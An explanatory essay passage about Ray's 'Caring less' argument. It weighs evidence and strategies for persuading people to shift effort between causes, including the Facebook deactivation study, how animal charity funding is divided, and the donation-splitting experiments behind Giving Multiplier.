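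The closest evidence comes from an experiment on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. According to a summary in LSE Business Review (2020), 90% of them stayed off, which freed an average of an hour a day. They spent the extra time offline, partly watching television and partly with friends and family.

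They did not make up for the lost news elsewhere. Their time spent on news fell by eight minutes a day, or 15%, and they did worse on a news quiz. They were also less politically polarised, reported greater well-being, and continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended.

The same reviewer liked to tell people that caring less about national politics would free energy for their communities and relationships. The Facebook result mildly supports that advice. But people spent some of the freed time watching television, so the result gives less support to the hope that an hour taken from one good cause will go to a better one.

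But using a platform less is not the same as caring less about something. The participants stopped using a website because researchers asked them to, not because they had decided that their friends or the elections mattered less. Much of their use may have been habit, which can stop without any change in priorities. Someone who stops working at a homeless shelter gives up a purpose and a group of colleagues, and may look for replacements in a way that someone who stops scrolling does not.

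Spisak and colleagues found that Americans began sharing climate links on Facebook again in the autumn of 2020, during severe wildfires, before sharing fell back. This also suggests that at least some of the people who had dropped the subject in the spring hadn't become permanently indifferent to it. But it took a fire to renew their interest, and the pandemic was still going on.

The findings on worry fit Ray's argument less well. If people don't have a fixed amount of worry, then calming them down about one threat doesn't make room for another. And if worrying about one problem makes people worry more about others, then people who stop worrying about one might also worry a little less about the rest. This is only a guess, because Sisco and colleagues studied a period when a new worry was arriving, not one when a worry was fading. Ray is surely right that people *can* move their concern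 elsewhere, but she gives no reason to think they usually will.

How much this matters depends on how much better the new cause is. Suppose an hour on the new cause does *k* times as much good as an hour on the old one, and an hour of television does none. Then asking someone to care less does more good than harm only if more than 1/*k* of the freed time goes to the new cause. At Avery's ratio of 100 to one, the break-even point is 1%, so the request could do more good than harm even if people wasted nearly all the freed time. If the new cause is twice as good, the break-even point is half the freed time. If it is only a quarter better, the break-even point is 80%, and an extra hour of television a day could cancel the gain.

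However, counting television as worthless is a little harsh. Ray wants people to have more slack as well as better priorities, and an exhausted volunteer who drops a cause and spends the evening watching television may need the rest.

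## How does the idea apply to choosing causes, and how can it be put to people?

That break-even point depends on *k*, and most people never put a number on how much better one cause is than another. Effective altruists at least try. They call this cause prioritisation: comparing whole problems, such as homelessness and pandemics, by how much good further effort on each would do. They usually look at scale (how much good it would do to solve part of the problem), tractability (how much of the problem extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem gets now). One common version multiplies the three:

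good per extra dollar = good from solving 1% of the problem × % of the problem solved by 1% more funding × % that one dollar adds to the funding

An enormous problem can therefore score badly because nobody knows what to do about it, or because it already has so much money that one more dollar hardly matters.

Someone who has just come into money can follow a ranking of causes without withdrawing support from any of them. But Avery's 40 hours already go to the shelter. If Avery ranks existential risk first and could help with it, every hour still spent at the shelter goes against the ranking. Someone who is talented at running shelters but not at research, however, might rank the causes the same way and still be right to stay.

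### Pets and farmed animals

Ray borrowed an image about scale and neglectedness from Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Importance of Evidence and Research in Effective Animal Advocacy* (2016). It compares the number of animals that people in the United States kill or use each year with the money that goes to animal charities. Farmed animals make up over 99% of these animals, but charities that focus on them get 1% of the donations. According to the philanthropy site Giving Compass, 90 large American shelters had a combined $1.2 billion in 2015, while ten large farmed animal groups had $19.9 million.

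Animal Charity Evaluators' *Donating to a Dog Charity* gives a more recent split of 95% for companion animals, 3% for farmed animals and 2% for laboratory animals, and warns readers to treat these figures as broad indicators. Faunalytics' *Increasing Donations Through Appeal Types, Exposure, And Donor Characteristics* quotes the older split as 66% for companion animals and 0.8% for farmed animals. The share going to pets has not necessarily grown, because the 2016 graphic also included other charities, while the new percentages add up to 100% without them. Counting only gifts to pets and farmed animals, the farmed share rose from about 1.2% to 3.1%.

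Animal Charity Evaluators also calculates that Americans slaughter more than 14,000 farmed animals for every dog or cat that a shelter euthanises. This shows how many farmed animals there are, but it is a poor guide to how much funding shelters deserve. If shelters found homes for half the animals they now euthanise, the ratio would double to more than 28,000, and their success would make them look even more overfunded.

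The split in funding is more useful for deciding where the next dollar should go. Of every $98 that goes to pets or farmed animals, pets get $95 and farmed animals get $3. One more dollar adds about 1% to the pets' sum and 33% to the farmed animals'. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each 1% rise in a cause's funding does a fixed amount of good, however much money the cause already has. The table shows the results if that amount is the same for both causes, 9 times as large for farmed animals, or 99 times as large for them.

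| Good from 1% more funding, farmed ÷ pets | Good from the next dollar, farmed ÷ pets | Best split of the $98, farmed / pets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | $49.00 / $49.00 |
| 9 | 285 | $88.20 / $9.80 |
| 99 | 3,135 | $97.02 / $0.98 |

In every row, the next dollar does far more good for farmed animals than for pets, and a single donor gives too little to change that. The present split would be ideal only if a 1% increase in funding did about 32 times as much good for pets as for farmed animals. But in no row should everyone stop giving to pets. As money moves out of shelters, each dollar left there does more good, so at some point it makes sense to stop.

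The table makes an assumption about tractability, which neither the graphic nor the 14,000 figure covers. FarmKind's *How Do Top Animal Welfare Charities Help 100x as Many Animals* cites an estimate that campaigns against cages help around 40 chickens per dollar, while looking after one shelter dog for a year costs several thousand dollars. If the dog's care costs $3,000, the same money could help 120,000 chickens. FarmKind promotes farmed animal charities and admits that the chickens' lives will still include much suffering, so a sceptic might cut the figure heavily. A 99% cut would still leave 1,200 chickens, and to prefer the shelter, a donor would have to value the dog's year of care above the improvements to all 1,200 chickens' lives.

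Someone can accept all of this and still think that pets matter. Christians for Impact's *Animal Shelters*, which applies the same three factors, ranks shelters among the least neglected causes in animal welfare but says this doesn't make them unimportant.

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) is similarly careful. The 2016 brochure asks people to care more, arguing that farmed animals deserve more attention and funding, and Ray added the "less about pets" herself. *Donating to a Dog Charity* comes closer to asking people to care less, since it addresses people who are about to give to dogs, but it starts by calling their compassion "deeply admirable". *Announcing ACE's 2025 Charity Recommendations* calls all work to help animals important before recommending charities for farmed and wild animals.

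Perhaps the group doesn't need to ask people to care less about pets. Faunalytics' *The People Who Support Animal Causes* found that 82% of donors to animal causes had given to companion animals in the past year and 12% to farmed animals. When donors were shown a range of charities and asked how they would divide an imaginary donation, 85% gave to companion animals and 26% to farmed ones. So showing people more charities may double the number who give to farmed animals without reducing the number who give to companion animals. But these are percentages of donors, and someone who divides the same $50 among more charities gives less to each, so shelters could keep all their donors and still lose money.

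### Acting without the feeling

People may also resist such rankings because 120,000 chickens don't feel 120,000 times as important as a dog. Nate Soares, whose "care-o-meter" (his term for his feelings of concern) stops at about 150 people, thinks nobody should wait for the feeling. He compares caring to courage, which means doing the right thing while afraid. In the same way, people can use what he calls manual control to act as though the world's problems are as big as they are, even without feeling it.

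Soares wants people to use manual control to do more, but they can also use it to do less for a particular cause. If Avery can work on existential risk without feeling 100 times as strongly about it, Avery can also leave the shelter without first feeling less for the people who sleep there. This makes Ray's request easier to follow than it sounds.

People who are asked to care less about one cause may drop it without taking up another. One reader of Soares's essay pointed out that Daniel decides he can't spare $3 for the birds but isn't shown giving the money to anything else. The reader thought that donors who think less about their giving might do more good. By the formula for *k*, Daniel's new reasoning does harm if he keeps the $3, even if his view of the birds is sound. Anyone who uses a ranking to persuade people to drop a cause should also suggest where to give the money instead.

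### A care-less argument about biodiversity

Ray says she used the idea herself in *Biodiversity for heretics*, a post about a value she thinks people over-invest in. She published it under the name eukaryote in May 2018, two months after "Caring less". In it, she argues that scientists probably study biodiversity (the number of species in a place) too much compared with things like abundance (the number of individual organisms).

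Her main evidence is a problem with interpreting experiments, taken from a 1997 paper by Huston. Ecosystems with more species often seem to do better, but adding species also raises the chance of including one that makes a big difference on its own. She imagines aliens who abduct humans in groups of various sizes and ask them to build radios. Larger groups succeed more often because they are more likely to include an engineer, but the aliens conclude that radio-building is a property of large groups. If one person in 100 is an engineer, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of including one, and a group of 100 has a 63% chance.

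Ray thinks researchers also count species because it is easier than counting individuals and because many people give species a special moral status. She writes that we know of 6,399 mammal species but have no idea, even very roughly, how many mammals there are. She herself thinks a species matters in much the same way as a fantastic painting, because it is beautiful, while an individual animal matters because it can feel.

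The two halves of the argument don't depend on each other. An ecologist could accept everything about the aliens and still think extinction is a moral disaster. The practical half has a gap. Ray supposes that researchers have to identify whatever they find anyway, so keeping a list of species takes little extra work. If so, asking them to care less about the list would free little time for counting beetles.

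Ray opens the post by saying that she isn't very confident, could be missing big things, and has done only a few hours of direct research. She says scientists should still study biodiversity and that the usual moral view deserves "a little questioning". She reports that *she* now cares less about species, but doesn't tell readers to do the same. Although she also wrote "Caring less", she ends this post by encouraging readers to care more about something else. She suggests that abundance and interactions between organisms might deserve much more attention, and puts "compared to biodiversity" in brackets.

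Ray's readers were often blunter and offered less argument. Besides recycling, the news and e-mail, one of them proposed caring less about global warming. This was the first entry in a list meant to show that such calls are possible. The same reader was impatient with everyone explaining why people can't say these things, and thought that if anyone could get past the obstacles, it should be the people on LessWrong.

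### Finding the words

Ray suggests putting fewer resources into something and giving other interests more time. A person can do both alone, but neither is advice on what to say to somebody else.

One LessWrong reader thought that people accept "prioritise less" more readily than "care less", perhaps because it sounds more tactical and less like a change in who you are. Another agreed, explaining that people see what they care about as an expression of their values, but what they prioritise as a description of what they are doing. Hardly anyone will say "I don't care about that" of a tragedy, even if they plan to do nothing about it. Prioritising is also what Ray means by caring in the practical sense, so using the word would avoid much of the confusion. But it only helps if the speaker keeps the "less", because managers who call every project crucial can just as easily call every project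 a priority.

People whose friends already agree with them may most need a distinction between agreeing and prioritising. In *Mandatory Obsessions* (November 2018), the Putanumonit blogger complains of being judged for being less obsessed with an issue than other people, even when they all take the same side.

A speaker can also name what the listener would gain. The reviewer who steers people away from national politics became less direct after reading Ray and realising what they were asking of people. They now expect more resistance and present the advice as a trade-off. This relies on the listener already thinking that, say, relationships matter more than politics. It would work less well on Avery's colleagues at the shelter, most of whom presumably don't think that existential risk matters more than homelessness.

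Another reader suggests replacing the request with a question. People who decide to care more about something should ask what they will do less of, and whether that is realistic. Giving up all procrastination, for example, is not. They may find that they should make a change, or that they already use their time well and have nothing to feel bad about. Asking this question seems the best option for the work meetings Ray's friend described. The speaker doesn't need to know anyone else's priorities, and an employee can ask it of a manager without attacking the project. Its weakness as persuasion is that people may answer that they will sleep less.

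Showing people two options together can change which one they choose. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* reports an experiment in which people who saw one charity at a time gave more to the one with lower overheads, while people who saw both together gave more to the one that achieved more for the money, without having to be told to care less about overheads. But choosing between causes is harder than choosing between charities, since donors who will happily switch to a better cancer charity are much less willing to switch to a malaria charity.

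Some messages asking people to care less barely differ from messages asking them to care more. One reader noted that a person who wanted everyone to care less about everything except climate change would just say "care more about climate change". Asking people to care less adds something only when the speaker has a particular thing in mind that they should care less about, and then the speaker has to mention it.

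Asking people to care less about something can backfire if mentioning it draws attention to it. A commenter on Eukaryote Writes Blog, notpeerreviewed, raised this worry and gave the example of editorials about Hillary Clinton's e-mails. The editorials' argument was that avoiding the rules her staff had to follow was unethical but not illegal, so people should move on to more important issues. The commenter thought this wasn't very successful.

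One example isn't enough to show that the extra attention was to blame. Readers may also have suspected the editorials of taking Clinton's side, and the phrase "more important issues" gave them nothing specific to think about instead. But if the commenter is right, the damage should depend on what the audience is already thinking about. An editorial can remind people of a scandal they had forgotten, whereas someone searching for a dog charity is already thinking about dogs, and people in a meeting already have the agenda in front of them.

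### Asking for both

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, and Lucius Caviola, then a postdoctoral researcher in his lab, tried an approach that doesn't ask people to care less about any cause. Greene says in Harvard Magazine's *Making Charitable Giving More Competent* (2023) that no one likes to hear "You should do this or that", so they asked people, "Why don't you do both?"

Caviola and Greene (2023), in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, let 895 Americans give up to $100 to charity or keep it, and then carried out one randomly chosen person's decision. Most participants named a favourite charity and then read about a deworming charity that experts rate as about 100 times as effective as a typical one, the same ratio as Avery's. Of those who had to choose one of the two, 18% chose the deworming charity. Another group could also split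 the gift equally between them, and 52% did. The average amount that went to deworming rose 76%, from $8.23 to $14.51.

Total giving was much the same in both groups, so most of the extra $6.28 must have come from the favourite charities. In the practical sense, the second group cared less about their favourites, though nobody had asked them to. In a post about the project on a forum for effective altruists, Caviola and Greene acknowledge that a dollar given ineffectively can't also be given effectively. But donors don't seem to feel the loss much, since those who split their gifts said that giving half to their favourite felt almost as meaningful as giving everything.

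Splitting may also protect the donor's reputation. Other participants rated someone who gave only to the effective charity as less warm, and someone who gave only to a favourite as less competent. The donor who split rated well on both warmth and competence. If advocates avoid asking people to care less about a cause for fear of looking heartless, they could suggest splitting instead.

However, when people could split their donation, the share giving everything to the deworming charity fell from 18% to 3%, so the compromise also attracted people who might otherwise have given that charity the full amount. If Avery divided the week equally between the shelter and work on existential risk, the total good would be 2,020 units, about 50 times what Avery achieves at the shelter alone and about half of what a complete move would achieve. Splitting a career is also harder to arrange than splitting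 a donation.

The method may not suit everyone, either. In a follow-up with Indian participants, 42% chose the effective charity even without a split, and offering a split didn't increase the amount that charity received. Americans also seem to like splitting partly for its own sake. *Factors impacting effective altruism* describes earlier experiments by Baron and Szymanska in which people gave something to a charity they knew to be less efficient. To check for this, Caviola and Greene offered three splits, each between the favourite and a different second charity. 56% of people chose the split with a charity described as highly effective, against 21% for a popular one and 22% for one with no description, so a taste for variety can't be the whole explanation.

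Caviola and Greene launched a donation website, Giving Multiplier, in November 2020. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Giving Multiplier*, the site adds between 9% and 90% to a donation if at least a tenth goes to a charity on its list of effective charities, and other donors supply the extra money. In the first 14 months, the median donor gave 60% to the effective charity, and 73% of donors had not heard of that charity before. These figures had no control group, so they show only that some people like the idea. By June 2026, Giving Multiplier had raised about $6.07 million.

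### What readers did with the essay

LessWrong members nominated "Caring less" for the forum's 2018 Review, and those who praised it mostly liked having something short to point to. One had explained the same observation many times before Ray's essay, and had since used the essay as a reference. The reviewer who talks people out of national politics said that the idea had been "in the air" and that Ray had given people a clear way to refer to it. That reviewer later wrote an essay inspired by hers.

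A less impressed reviewer thought the essay was valuable mainly for prompting Benquo's reply about the dilution effect. The reviewer called this "not nothing" but not outstanding, because the essay doesn't really explore what happens when the person asking and the person listening want different things. That description is fair, since Ray mostly imagines friendly advice. The cases are harder when the adviser has a cause to promote.

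In the *2018 Review*, 59 members voted on 75 posts. "Caring less" made neither the top 15 nor the separate top 15 for posts that weren't about AI. The result is a rough measure of readers' opinions, since a typical post got votes from only 17 people, and a few moderately strong votes could move it about ten places.

During the review, Ray said that the essay had aged well and that she still endorsed it. She had thought little more about it, but had been "quietly hoping" that others would write about strategies for caring less and about cases where somebody should argue for it. She hadn't seen any such writing.
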